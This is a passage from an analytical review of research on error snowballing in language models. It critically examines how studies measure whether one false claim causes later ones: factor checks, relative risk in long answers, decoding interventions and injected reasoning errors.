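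Step-by-step prompting didn't help everywhere. LLaMA-2-70B-chat made fewer errors on flights and senators, but its wrong answers on primes rose from 248 to 367. ChatGPT and GPT-4 still got more than half of the combined questions wrong despite the prompt. The team read the replies and found that the models had gone back to committing to answers early.

Models don't always write out their reasoning when a prompt asks for it. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) reused the 500 primes, added 500 composite numbers and asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4's average reply fell from 638 characters in the March 2023 version to 3.9 in the June version, which usually replied with just "[No]", and accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. An experimenter who compares prompts with and without a request for reasoning therefore has to check that the replies differ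 in the intended way.

Changing how the software picks each token made little difference to the overall error rate. Zhang and colleagues had always taken the most probable token (temperature 0). Higher temperatures make less probable tokens more likely to be picked, which might help a model avoid a bad first word. At a temperature of 0.9, GPT-4's error rate was 81.7% instead of 83.4%, and its average recognition rate was 84.9% instead of 87.0%. With LLaMA-2-70B-chat they also tried beam search, which keeps several candidate replies going and can drop one that started badly. Keeping ten candidates cut the wrong answers about primes from 248 to 176 but raised those about senators from 265 to 365, and the overall error rate stayed at 66.7%.

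### Whether the wrong answer caused the false claim

Every question in a set has the same right answer, so a model that always gives the other answer gets every question wrong without any reasoning. This seems to have happened with the primes. In the test by Chen and colleagues, the June version of GPT-4 called 98.7% of the numbers composite (the paper prints 99.7%, but the two figures it adds are 49.9% and 48.8%). The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), a response to an early version of their paper that used only primes, reports a further test on 500 composite numbers with no factor below 30, in which the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". The March version may have scored better in the test by Chen and colleagues because many of their composites have easy factors like 2 or 5.

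The error rates that Zhang and colleagues report are therefore weak evidence of how well a model tests primes. The false factorisations are still errors, though. A model with a habit of answering "No" went on to write that 9791 is 13 × 751.

A habit of answering "No" could also inflate the recognition rate. The correct answer to every factor check is "No", because the numbers being tested are prime. A model that favours "No" would wrongly answer that 9791 isn't prime and rightly answer that 13 doesn't divide it, without doing any arithmetic for either. Between 2023 and March 2024, GPT-3.5's error rate on primes rose from 67.8% to 94.6%, and its recognition rate rose from 36.9% to 99.4%. A growing preference for "No" would produce both changes. Asking about true factors as well, such as whether 7 divides 9793, would show whether the model can distinguish true factors from false ones, but the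 paper reports no such control.

This explanation doesn't work as well for the other two sets, where the wrong answer is yes and the right reply to the check is no. In the printed senator examples, GPT-4 also answered yes when the check was on a true claim about the state someone had represented.

Another objection is that the check is easier than the original question. Establishing that 9791 is prime requires ruling out 25 possible prime factors, while the check concerns one number at a time. GPT-4's 87% is therefore not the share of wrong answers that it could have avoided. I think the main finding still holds, because it concerns the supporting claim and not the first answer. But the new session both removes the wrong answer and replaces free writing with a pointed question from the user. The question alone might be enough for the model to recognise the false claim, which could be tested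 by asking it in the original session, straight after the wrong answer.

Finally, Zhang and colleagues did not test replies that start from a corrected first answer. Snowballed claims are supposed to be ones that the model "otherwise would not make", so the natural comparison is to start the reply with "Yes" and see whether the false claim still appears. With primes the result is easy to predict, since a reply that begins by calling 9791 prime does not need a factorisation. The wrong answer does matter in that sense, because no true factorisation can support it. A model that starts with "No" must therefore give a false one, stay vague or take the answer back, as GPT-4 did in a few cases.

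The computation behind "No" might already have favoured 13 as a factor. The answer and the explanation would then have a common cause, rather than the model settling on an answer first and making up a reason afterwards. A more informative experiment would be to force a wrong first answer on questions that the model normally gets right.

The step-by-step results are the best evidence here that answering before reasoning does harm. When GPT-4 reasoned first, the number of its false claims that it could recognise as false fell from 1,086 to 55. But this prompt both delays the answer and lets the model do more computation before giving it, and either could account for the improvement. Chen and colleagues also found cases where a wrong first answer did not lead to a wrong explanation. The March version of GPT-3.5 tended to write "No" first and reason afterwards, and its reasoning could still end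 with the correct statement that 17077 is prime. They scored the answer as wrong, although the false claim had not snowballed.

### Single steps and whole chains

Newer benchmarks make a similar comparison between what a model gets right in isolation and what it gets right in a chain. Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, wrote 967 multiple-choice questions that each take four steps, or hops. One asks which political party was founded a certain number of years before 1968, in the country of the author of *Candida*. The number of years is the number of three-person committees that one can form from seven people. The steps are:

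1. The author of *Candida* is Bernard Shaw.
2. Shaw was a citizen of Ireland.
3. Seven people can form 35 committees of three.
4. The Irish party founded 35 years before 1968 is Fine Gael.

Gu and colleagues gave models both the full questions and the separate steps, with the correct answers to earlier steps filled in. "Direct" means the prompt asked only for the letter of the answer. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

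| Model and prompt | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Full question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct | 85.6 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 66.1 | 49.2 |
| GPT-5.4, step by step | 93.8 | 95.7 | 92.7 | 79.6 | 70.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | 90.6 | 88.3 | 87.5 | 68.5 | 55.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, step by step | 93.6 | 95.9 | 93.4 | 80.1 | 73.1 |

The scores on full questions are much lower, but this can happen without one error leading to another, because small error rates add up over several steps. If GPT-5.4's errors were independent, it would get all four steps right 66.2% of the time, the product of its four step-by-step scores. It got 70.8% of the full questions right. The difference could come from lucky guesses among the four options or from errors that cluster in the same questions.

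On questions where a model got every separate step right, its accuracy on the full question averaged only about 60% with direct prompting. Step-by-step prompting added 21.9 points, so models still failed on nearly a fifth of these questions. As with the false factorisations, the model answered correctly when asked about each part separately. But direct replies contain hardly any written reasoning (GPT-5.4's averaged 13 tokens), so an earlier false statement usually can't explain the failure. The model may have failed to work out which steps the question required, or to combine them. This weakens Zhang and colleagues' inference, because a model can have the relevant knowledge and still go wrong without first writing down an error.

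*Omanic* also includes a corrected run, which the snowballing experiments lack. At each step, models received either the correct earlier answers or their own earlier answers, mistakes included. With direct prompting, the error rate at step 4 was 28.3% with the correct answers and 33.0% with the models' own, a difference of 4.7 points. Earlier errors therefore do cause later ones, but most of the errors at step 4 come from the difficulty of the step. Counting errors by position alone would wrongly attribute many of the errors caused by difficulty to propagation.

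The 4.7-point average also includes questions where the model's earlier answers were right, so there was no error to carry forward. The effect of an actual earlier error must be larger, but its size can't be calculated from the averages.

### Slips on facts the model gets right alone

*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* applies the separate question to ordinary chains of thought, which don't start with a yes-or-no answer. Its team gave 2,500 mathematics problems to Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, two small models from Alibaba. For each wrong answer, a much larger model found the faulty sentence and judged whether it contradicted the problem or earlier working, or was false in itself. The team turned only the sentences that were false in themselves into standalone questions for the small model. "Facts" here include calculations, and the instructions give 7 × 8 = 54 as an example of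 a factual error.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct answered 66.3% of the problems correctly. The remaining cases break down as follows, with a second judge's labels for the same reasoning:

| Type of error | Qwen3-235B as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the problem or earlier working | 7.1% | 10.2% |
| False, and also wrong when asked alone | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| False, but right when asked alone | 22.8% | 21.0% |

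The paper's figure of nearly 70% comes from the last row. With the second judge, the share is 59%. But neither judge turned every contradiction into a standalone question, so the denominator includes untested errors. On the errors that were tested, the small model answered 86% correctly with the first judge and 83% with the second. These rates are about as high as GPT-4's in the snowballing experiments, though the method is different.

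The paper calls these errors "context-sensitive" and attributes them to interference from the surrounding reasoning. That interference can't usually be an earlier false claim, because the judge was told to pick the earliest sentence that sent the reasoning off course. In a printed example from a related model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the reasoning is correct until the model adds up the proper divisors of 220 and gets 304 instead of 284, which looks like a slip in a long sum. The same model might have got the sum right on a second attempt with exactly the same context, and a single standalone question can't rule that out. Testing this would require rerunning the faulty step several times in its original context and comparing the error rate with that of the standalone question.

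There is some separate evidence that context affects accuracy. In one study, a language model was told to add irrelevant but distracting details to existing problems without changing the right answer. On grade-school word problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 75.1%, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking's fell from 94.8% to 81.5%. The drops were smaller on harder mathematics, at 6 to 8 points. If the added details were harmless, the models lost accuracy without any false statement in their context.

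## Whether one false claim makes the next more likely

The separate-session check tests one claim at a time, and only where a model has defended a wrong answer. Researchers can look for the same effect more widely by letting a model write a long answer, such as a biography, and checking every claim in it. If false claims follow false claims more often than they follow true ones, the earlier error may have caused the later one. The usual measure is the relative risk:

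RR = P(next claim false | this claim false) / P(next claim false | this claim true)

A relative risk of 1 means that false claims are equally common after false and true claims, and a relative risk of 2 means that they are twice as common after false ones. But the design relies on errors the model makes on its own, so differences in difficulty can distort the comparison.

### How a hard topic can look like snowballing

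Suppose a model writes biographies, half of them about obscure people and half about famous ones. In the obscure half 90% of claims are false, and in the famous half 10% are. Within each biography the claims are independent, so no error causes another. These are the expected counts for 1,000 pairs of successive claims:

| Subject | First claim false | Of these, next also false | First claim true | Of these, next false |
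|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure | 450 | 405 | 50 | 45 |
| Famous | 50 | 5 | 450 | 45 |
| All | 500 | 410 (82%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

The relative risk is about 4.6 even with no causal effect of one claim on the next. A false claim is evidence that the subject is obscure, and the model gets most things about obscure subjects wrong.

### Relative risk in long answers

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that errors snowball faster in larger models. The paper covers eleven open-weight models with their thinking modes off: six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, two OLMo-3 models and three Llama 3 models. The prompts come from three benchmarks: 64 biography subjects from FActScore, 401 open-ended topics from LongFact++, and 48 subjects from WildHallucinations that people had brought up with real chatbots. A Claude model split each answer into claims and searched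 for evidence on the web, or in a fixed set of pages for WildHallucinations. Claims for which Claude found no support count as false, probably including some that are true but poorly documented.

The relative risks come from four of the Qwen3 models on LongFact++. "Mixed" answers contain at least one supported and one unsupported claim.

| Model | All answers: false after true, after false | RR | Mixed answers: false after true, after false | RR |
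|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74%, 95% | 1.28 | 74%, 80% | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 44%, 84% | 1.93 | 48%, 68% | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 33%, 75% | 2.25 | 39%, 60% | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23%, 65% | 2.85 | 29%, 50% | 1.71 |

Every 95% confidence interval excludes 1, though the interval for the smallest model's mixed answers barely does. For models with 1.7B parameters or more, the gap between the two mixed rates stays at about 20 percentage points. The ratio therefore grows because its denominator shrinks, which matters when ranking models.

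Chakrabarti restricts the sample to mixed answers to control for topic difficulty. The drop from 2.85 to 1.71 suggests that difficulty accounts for a good part of the raw figure. But the restriction removes only answers that are entirely true or entirely false. If each biography in the example has ten claims, about 35% of the obscure ones are entirely false and about 35% of the famous ones entirely true. Without those, the rates are 72% and 28%, a relative risk of 2.6. The example is deliberately extreme, but it shows that a mixed-answer figure of 1.71 can occur without any snowballing.

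The restriction can also lower the figure. Among the obscure biographies alone, the relative risk should be exactly 1, but dropping the wholly false ones lowers it to 0.93 because that removes the longest runs of false claims. The mixed figure could therefore be too high or too low, depending on how much difficulty varies between topics and how long the answers are.

A better control compares each claim with the error rate of the answer it belongs to. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, using biographies of 183 people that GPT-4o wrote. They scored each false claim as 1 and each true claim as 0, subtracted the answer's average, and calculated the autocorrelation between scores at different distances in the answer. An autocorrelation of 0 means the scores are unrelated, and 1 means they always match. It was about 0.1 for adjacent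 claims and close to zero for claims further apart. The researchers concluded that errors propagate only weakly and briefly.

This result is closer to Chakrabarti's than it looks. If a share p of the claims in a long answer are false, and neighbouring claims have an autocorrelation of r, the rate of false claims is about p + r(1 − p) after a false claim and p − rp after a true one. With p at 9%, roughly GPT-4o's error rate, and r at 0.1, these rates are 18% and 8%, a relative risk of 2.2. That is higher than any of the mixed figures in the table. One team called an effect of this size weak because it measured a correlation, but the same effect looks large when expressed as a ratio.

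Neither measure accounts for claims that come from the same sentence. A sentence about the wrong film can yield a false title, year and director, all of which may come from a single confusion. This would link errors in neighbouring claims but not in distant ones, as in the GPT-4o biographies. Comparing pairs of claims within a sentence to pairs that cross a sentence boundary would help test this explanation, but neither paper reports that comparison.

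There is also some direct evidence against a lasting effect. When Zhao and colleagues falsified details in the opening sentence and had GPT-4o continue, 91.2% of later facts were correct, compared with 90.8% when the opening was left unchanged.

### Why later claims are worse

Errors also become more common towards the end of an answer, as they would if errors accumulated. Chakrabarti fits a logistic regression of each claim's truth on its relative position, with a separate baseline for every answer. The slope is the change in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), over the whole answer. The "initial gap" is the error rate at the start, and "knowledge degradation" is its proportional rise from start to end. The figures below are for Qwen3 on LongFact++. The last two percentage columns are calculated from the paper's numbers.

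| Model | Errors at start | Proportional rise | Errors at end | Rise in points | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | 71.8% | 8.8 | 0.40 |
| 1.7B | 38.3% | 48.5% | 56.9% | 18.6 | 0.75 |
| 4B | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49.4% | 22.9 | 1.00 |
| 8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | 41.7% | 20.5 | 0.98 |
| 14B | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34.1% | 15.4 | 0.81 |
| 32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28.1% | 17.0 | 1.14 |

The larger models are more accurate at both the start and the end of the answer. Their false-claim rate rises by a larger proportion mainly because it starts lower. In percentage points, the rise is largest for the 4B model, and the slope nearly triples across the range of model sizes. The paper's headline claim that degradation grows up to 39 times comes from the biographies, where the proportional rise goes from 5.8% for the 1.7B model to 229.6% for the 32B model. But 90.1% of the 1.7B model's claims were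 false at the start, so it had little room to get worse. Chakrabarti points out that the slope is statistically significant in 20 of 22 fits. This is evidence that accuracy declines, but not that the decline grows with model size.

The decline in accuracy is also a poor explanation for the relative risk. If the error rate rose steadily over ten claims from 21.2% to 41.7%, the figures for Qwen3-8B, and nothing else connected the claims, the relative risk would be only about 1.05.

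Zhao and colleagues also found the decline in GPT-4o, whose accuracy fell from about 94.5% in 100-word biographies to 90.5% in 500-word ones. They attribute it to "facts exhaustion", meaning that a model starts with its most reliable facts and then has to use less reliable ones. Two experiments support this explanation.

In the first experiment, GPT-4o wrote a section on a person's early life and then a 200-word section on their career. Lengthening the first section from 100 to about 400 words hardly changed the accuracy of the second (from 92.50% to 92.26%), although the longer section presumably contained more errors. In the second experiment, the model wrote either 400 words on one topic or 200 words on each of two. The team pooled the answers so that both conditions covered the same topics at the same total length. Accuracy was 2.25 to 2.86 points higher when the model changed topic halfway.

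These differences are small, and GPT-4o makes so few errors that its context may never have contained many. A 1.7B model that gets half its claims wrong could behave differently. Still, the position analysis is weak evidence of snowballing, because a separate baseline for each answer doesn't control for a model stating easy facts first.

### Bias, variance and a stronger model

Chakrabarti also has an experiment, which changes the model's probabilities as it writes. It relies on comparing the model with a stronger one. For each candidate next token x, the disagreement is

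δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

where p_M is the model's probability and p_O is the stronger model's. A positive score means that the smaller model favours the token more. The average score, weighted by the smaller model's probabilities, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The paper calls this the bias, and calls the variance of the scores the risk. The two add up to the mean squared disagreement:

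E[δ²] = KL² + Var[δ]

For example, a smaller model might give Paris and Lyon a 50% chance each as somebody's birthplace, while a stronger model gives Paris 80% and Lyon 20%. The scores are −0.47 for Paris and 0.92 for Lyon. Their average is 0.22, so the squared bias is 0.05. The variance is 0.48, which is most of the total of 0.53. Neither the squared bias nor the variance measures truth, since the smaller model would be closer if the person was born in Lyon.

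In the Qwen3 models, bias and variance both shrink with size, but bias shrinks faster, so variance's share of the total grows from 31% at 1.7B parameters to 49% at 14B. In Chakrabarti's explanation, snowballing happens when the model draws a bad token while its disagreement with the stronger model is widely spread, and then has to treat that token as a premise. The model's own uncertainty soon returns to normal, because fluent text is easy to continue, but its disagreement with the stronger model lasts longer.

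The measurements show this order, but only over a few tokens. After the first false claim begins, the model's uncertainty falls halfway back to its later level in under one token, while the spread of disagreement takes 3.4 to 4.6 tokens. For Qwen3-8B, the standard deviation was 0.75 before the false claim, 1.51 at its first token and 0.82 afterwards. In the experiment described below, a 256-token answer contained about eight claims, or roughly one every 30 tokens, so most of the extra disagreement would have gone before the next claim began.

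Another awkward result comes from 32 prompts that Chakrabarti reran with each model always taking its most probable token. This rules out unlucky draws, yet the mixed relative risk rose for three of the four models (from 1.57 to 2.14 for Qwen3-4B, for example). The sample is small, but the increase would make sense if much of the association reflects what the model knows about the topic.

### Narrowing the disagreement

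The experiment runs both models together. Whenever the stronger model favours a token that the smaller one unusually underrates, the software adjusts the smaller model's probabilities for two tokens:

q(x) ∝ p_M(x) × exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

Here μ is the original average score. The first term in the exponent lowers the probability of tokens whose scores are far from μ in either direction, and λ sets how strongly. The software chooses ν to keep the average at μ. The adjustment therefore narrows the spread without simply pulling the smaller model towards the stronger one. KL isn't exactly fixed, because the new distribution's divergence from the stronger model is slightly larger than μ.

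With the best setting for each of six models, the share of false claims in the rest of the answer fell by between 35% (OLMo-3-7B, from 60.6% to 39.4%) and 74% (Llama-3.2-3B, from 45.7% to 11.9%). Answers stayed the same length and the number of claims changed by less than 10%, so the improvement didn't come from shorter answers or far fewer claims. In the Qwen3 and OLMo models, settings meant to widen the disagreement had no benefit or did harm. This is good evidence that narrowing the disagreement matters and that a random disturbance wouldn't have worked as well.

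The reduction in errors that Chakrabarti reports isn't good evidence that one false claim causes another. The adjustment acts on 16 to 48 tokens per answer, at points where the two models disagree in a particular way, and doesn't remove or correct earlier false claims. It could prevent each error separately, so even if errors were completely independent, a stronger model's help at the difficult tokens could still eliminate half of them. Chakrabarti also chose the best setting after seeing the results, with only about 20 starting answers for each Qwen3 and OLMo model, and describes the reductions as an upper limit.

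A second version of the experiment comes closer to the question. It takes answers with two false claims in a row, narrows the disagreement only in the text between them, and checks the claim that the model writes next. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims, depending on the model and setting. But Chakrabarti selected the pairs because the second claim was false, so the comparison rate is 100% by construction. Any change that sends the text down a new path gives the model another chance to say something true. In ordinary mixed answers, that happens quite often after a false claim:

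| Model | True claims after a false one, without intervention | Second false claims prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32% | 21% to 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40% | 50% to 52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 33% to 39% |

Only the 4B model did better than a fresh attempt might have done. The milder setting worked better than the stronger one in six of the seven models tested. If narrowing the disagreement is what helps, the stronger setting should have worked better, but the samples of 15 to 31 claims are too small to read much into this. The experiment also lacks a control run that changes the text between the claims without narrowing the disagreement.

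### Restarting a failed solution

The studies of long answers leave out reasoning models. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, examined a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using its solutions to problems from the AMC and AIME, two American mathematics competitions. They split each solution at blank lines and had Gemini 3 Pro label the segments, and people checked the quality. They call a segment invalid if it introduces an error that prevents the model from reaching the right answer. A failure onset is an invalid segment that follows a valid one.

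Over 85% of the onsets came in the first 30% of the solution, and 43.5% of the solutions had exactly one invalid segment. An error can persist even in a solution with one invalid segment, because these labels mark only the steps that introduce an error. If a solution correctly derives 72 and 18 from the incorrect 92, those later steps are not marked invalid and do not raise the relative risk. Relative risk therefore measures persistence only if the labels count inherited errors as false.

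The 85% figure is harder to interpret. Failed solutions were much longer than successful ones, and most of the extra length came after the error. An error at segment 20 is halfway through a 40-segment solution but only a fifth of the way through a 100-segment one, so errors may appear to start early partly because so much text follows them. The error also may not have caused the extra text, because a hard problem can produce both.

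Zhu and colleagues then had the model continue several times from the last valid segment before each onset. In more than 20% of the failed solutions, at least one new continuation reached the right answer, so the model could have avoided the original error. In the others, every new continuation failed even though the error was no longer in the context, which suggests that the problem was too hard for the model from that point.

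Restarting from before the error helps separate bad luck from difficulty, but it doesn't measure persistence, because the model never continues from text that contains the error. To measure that, the researchers would also have to restart from just after the error. If the model solved the problem in 30% of restarts from before the error and 10% from after it, the 20-point gap would estimate how much leaving a natural error in place lowers the success rate, on the same problem and with nearly the same prefix.

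Their correction method, GUARD, doesn't fill the gap either. When uncertainty is high, it tries three short continuations, including ones that start with "Wait," and "Let me reconsider:", and keeps the one with the lowest uncertainty. It also cuts off hesitation near the end of the token budget. Average accuracy over eight benchmarks rose from 36.2% to 45.0% for the 1.5B model. But GUARD acts on uncertainty whether or not the model has made an error, so the gain could come from avoiding errors, repairing them or stopping in time.

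### Correcting a model's own false claim

In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed false claims through DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about RFCs, the documents that define internet standards. RFCs are convenient because each has a fixed title, date and list of documents it replaces. In one case, they asked the model which RFC was made obsolete by RFC 3866. The model misidentified RFC 3866 as a document about email headers, when it is about language tags in a directory protocol. It then tried to recall older email standards, invented a web page that confirmed the false title, and concluded that RFC 3866 hadn't replaced anything. The invented page looks like snowballing because it is a new false claim that supports an earlier one.

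GPT-4o-mini labelled each false claim by whether, over the whole chain of thought, the model ultimately accepted it, corrected it, or rejected it without replacing it. The table covers false claims that the model produced itself.

| Chains of thought | False claims per chain | Accepted | Corrected | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question, wrong answer | 6.73 | 45.6% | 41.7% | 12.8% |
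| Question containing false facts, wrong answer | 5.25 | 56.0% | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary question, right answer | 0.73 | 73.7% | 15.8% | 10.5% |

In the first group, the model eventually gave up more than half of its false claims, so a natural error in a long chain of thought often doesn't last. Surprisingly, it accepted a larger share of its false claims when its final answer was right, but there were far fewer of them, and they may have concerned details that didn't matter. (The paper's figures for this group are inconsistent, since the same table elsewhere gives 0.25 false claims per chain.) In the second group, the model accepted only 25.9% of the false facts supplied in the question, less than half the rate for its own false claims.

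Lu and colleagues sorted the chains by outcome before counting, so these rates don't measure how often an accepted false claim leads to a wrong answer. Their argument that reflection amplifies errors has the same problem. On ordinary questions, chains with wrong answers averaged 9.33 moments of reflection, and chains with right answers averaged 4.40. But a model that lacks the information to answer a question could easily reflect more and make more mistakes, even if reflection didn't cause the mistakes.

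They also tested the effect of correcting false claims, so of these studies, this one comes closest to testing how a natural error affects later reasoning. In 40 chains, the OpenAI model o3 found the first false claim and wrote a correction in the style of the model's own reasoning. The team inserted the correction before, at or after the false claim, deleted everything that followed, and had a model continue. Human reviewers judged that the new reasoning accepted 71.83% of the edits, but only 22.5% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Earlier corrections had more effect than later ones.

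The paper calls this "chain disloyalty", meaning that the reasoning resists correction, but there are simpler explanations. The model that continued the reasoning was a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which may not have known the facts needed to finish the answer even with the first error corrected. In one printed case, the correction made the model drop a false claim, but other errors remained and the answer was still wrong. The reviewers also counted a hallucination as persistent if the new answer contained any factual error, even one unrelated to the original.

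The experiment does not test the 14B model continuing from the same point without a correction. The 22.5% could therefore include answers that would have been right without the correction, simply because a different model tried again.

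## Injecting an error and reading the continuation

With natural errors, the difficulty of the problem could explain any later mistakes. Experimenters get round this by taking a problem that the model has solved and writing the error in themselves:

1. Give the model a problem, and keep its solution if the answer is right.
2. Split the working into steps and choose one.
3. Replace that step with a false version.
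4. Delete everything after it.
5. Have the model continue from the altered text to a final answer.
6. Check the answer, and label how the continuation dealt with the error.

In the pens problem, the experimenter changes "12 × 8 = 96" to "12 × 8 = 92" and deletes the later steps, because they would reveal the correct values, 76 and 19. If the model answers 18, it has almost certainly used the 92.

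Writing a false step is harder than it looks, especially for a language model. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) give an example in which putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number produces a number 12 less than nine times the original. Their "incorrect" step is that the new number equals 500 plus the original and is 12 less than nine times the original, which is true. A model that continues from a true step and gets the right answer hasn't recovered from an error, so counting such cases as recoveries inflates the recovery rate.

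Some experimenters inject an error without starting from the tested model's own solution. For *Perturbed-Math-100*, a dataset in *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025), GPT-4o-mini wrote one step with a subtle error for each of 100 mathematics problems. This is quicker, but the tested model may never have been able to solve the problem, so its failures mean little unless they are compared with its accuracy when no error is injected.

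### Whether the answer depends on the working

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes an early version of the procedure, called the "adding mistakes" test. They wanted to know whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer at all, or whether the answer is already determined before the model writes the reasoning.

The experiment used a chat model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. A second model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain a mistake, which was plausible at least 80% of the time. The chat model continued from there, and a final message asked for the single most likely answer. In one question, 30% of people own a TV and 24% of those own at least four. The second model changed the 24% to 20%, and the chat model then calculated 6% instead of 7.2%. None of the options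 was 6%, so it picked 4.67%, although the correct answer, 7.2%, was slightly closer to 6%.

The score is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the possible positions of the mistake. It was 52% on algebra problems, 21% on a broad set of exam questions and 7% on easy science questions.

These figures don't measure how often errors persist. If the model writes "wait, it was 24%" and corrects the sum, its original answer stands, so the test treats its reasoning as having no influence, even though the model evidently read the mistake. The test also included incorrect solutions, and the model got only 43% of the algebra problems right, so many of the changed answers had been wrong to begin with. The model also picked its words partly at random, so some answers would probably have changed with no mistake in the text.

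Lanham and colleagues found that their largest model's answers usually depended less on its reasoning than a smaller model's did. They saw this as a problem for anyone who wants to learn from the reasoning how the model reached its answer. In a study of persistence, the same result would be reassuring, since an error in text that the model doesn't use can't do much harm.

### Three outcomes

Jia and Mu scored whether the answer became wrong and, if it didn't, how the model avoided the error. They started from 7,691 questions that Gemma-2-9B-IT had answered correctly in at least three steps. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and BBH (a collection of hard reasoning tasks). They altered a step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and labelled 21,238 continuations. The table gives the percentage of continuations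 that propagated the error for each of the seven alterations.

| Alteration | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a number | 8.6 | – | – |
| Swap an operation, such as + for − | 2.6 | – | – |
| Confidently assert a wrong answer | – | 31.0 | 43.8 |
| Rule out the correct answer | – | 26.4 | 43.4 |
| Reverse a conclusion | – | 24.5 | 43.5 |
| Insert a misleading analogy | – | 20.5 | 41.3 |
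| Contradict a factual premise | – | 8.5 | 32.4 |

Overall, the continuations divided as follows:

| Outcome | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propagation | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Explicit correction | 1.6% | 36.3% | 21.7% |
| Silent bypass | 94.5% | 41.5% | 37.4% |
| Accuracy before alteration | 86.5% | 74.8% | 57.9% |

The boundary between bypass and correction depends on the judge's prompt. Suppose the model follows "12 × 8 = 92" with "Giving away 20 leaves 76". It has ignored the error, which could be called bypass, but it has also used the right value, 96, which counts as correction under the main prompt. Such cases explain why the share of bypass varied so much between the four prompts. The prompts couldn't affect the propagation count, because every continuation with a wrong final answer counts as propagation, and Jia and Mu re-judged only the others. The count's stability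 across prompts is therefore not evidence that it is accurate.

Two people also labelled 500 of the continuations and classified 86 of 119 supposed corrections as bypass. The prompt that agreed best with their labels also gave the highest share of bypass, 89.2%. Gemma therefore seems to have recovered mostly without comment, and the 36.3% and 21.7% in the table are probably much too high.

A wrong final answer is a clear criterion, but the software has to read the answer correctly. On BBH, where many answers are words or letters, it sometimes took a stray "A" in the text as the answer. The annotators checked 35 BBH continuations that counted as propagation and found that 14 had reached the right answer. If that share holds for the rest, propagation on BBH falls from 40.9% to about 25%, hardly more than on MMLU, where the annotators found no such mistakes.

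The scoring can also miss errors that persist. If a continuation partly follows the error and a second mistake happens to make the final answer correct, the judge is instructed to classify it as bypass.

### Continuing from the unaltered text

The procedure above lacks a control. A model that solved a problem once may fail on a second attempt with nothing wrong in its working, and those failures look like propagation. The remedy is to have the model continue from the unaltered prefix as well. These numbers are invented:

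| Invented example | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after the unaltered prefix | 1% | 37% |
| Wrong after the altered prefix | 5% | 41% |
| Difference made by the error | 4 points | 4 points |

Somebody who ran only the altered prefixes would report propagation of 5% and 41%, and conclude that errors spread eight times as often on hard problems. In fact the error adds the same 4 points to both. Writing b for the failure rate after the unaltered prefix and f for the rate after the altered one, the effect of the error is f − b. The share of otherwise successful continuations that it spoils is

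(f − b) / (1 − b)

which here is 4.0% for the easy problems and 6.3% for the hard ones.

A 37% failure rate from a correct prefix is plausible. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions by five reasoning models, kept the first three quarters of each, and had the same model finish it again. From these unaltered prefixes, the models reached the same answer 45.0% to 95.5% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. These averages cover only problems that the model solves some of the time, but a hard benchmark contains many of those.

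Jia and Mu don't describe any continuations from unaltered prefixes. They had the model always take its most probable token, so an unaltered prefix should reproduce the original solution without failures. That would be useless as a control, because any change to the wording, even a harmless one, can make the model depart from the original solution and solve the rest of the problem again. The control in their setup should be a prefix with a harmless edit.

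Without one, their results are hard to interpret. This table compares propagation in some MMLU subjects with how often Gemma got the original questions wrong:

| MMLU subject | Wrong on the original questions | Propagation |
|---|---|---|
| High-school psychology | 7% | 7.5% |
| High-school geography | 10% | 9.8% |
| High-school chemistry | 31% | 30.6% |
| Electrical engineering | 40% | 25.8% |
| College computer science | 45% | 42.1% |
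| College mathematics | 64% | 52.2% |

Something like this would happen even if the planted errors did nothing and the model just had to solve each problem again. (It should fail somewhat less often than the middle column suggests, because it had already solved these particular questions once.)

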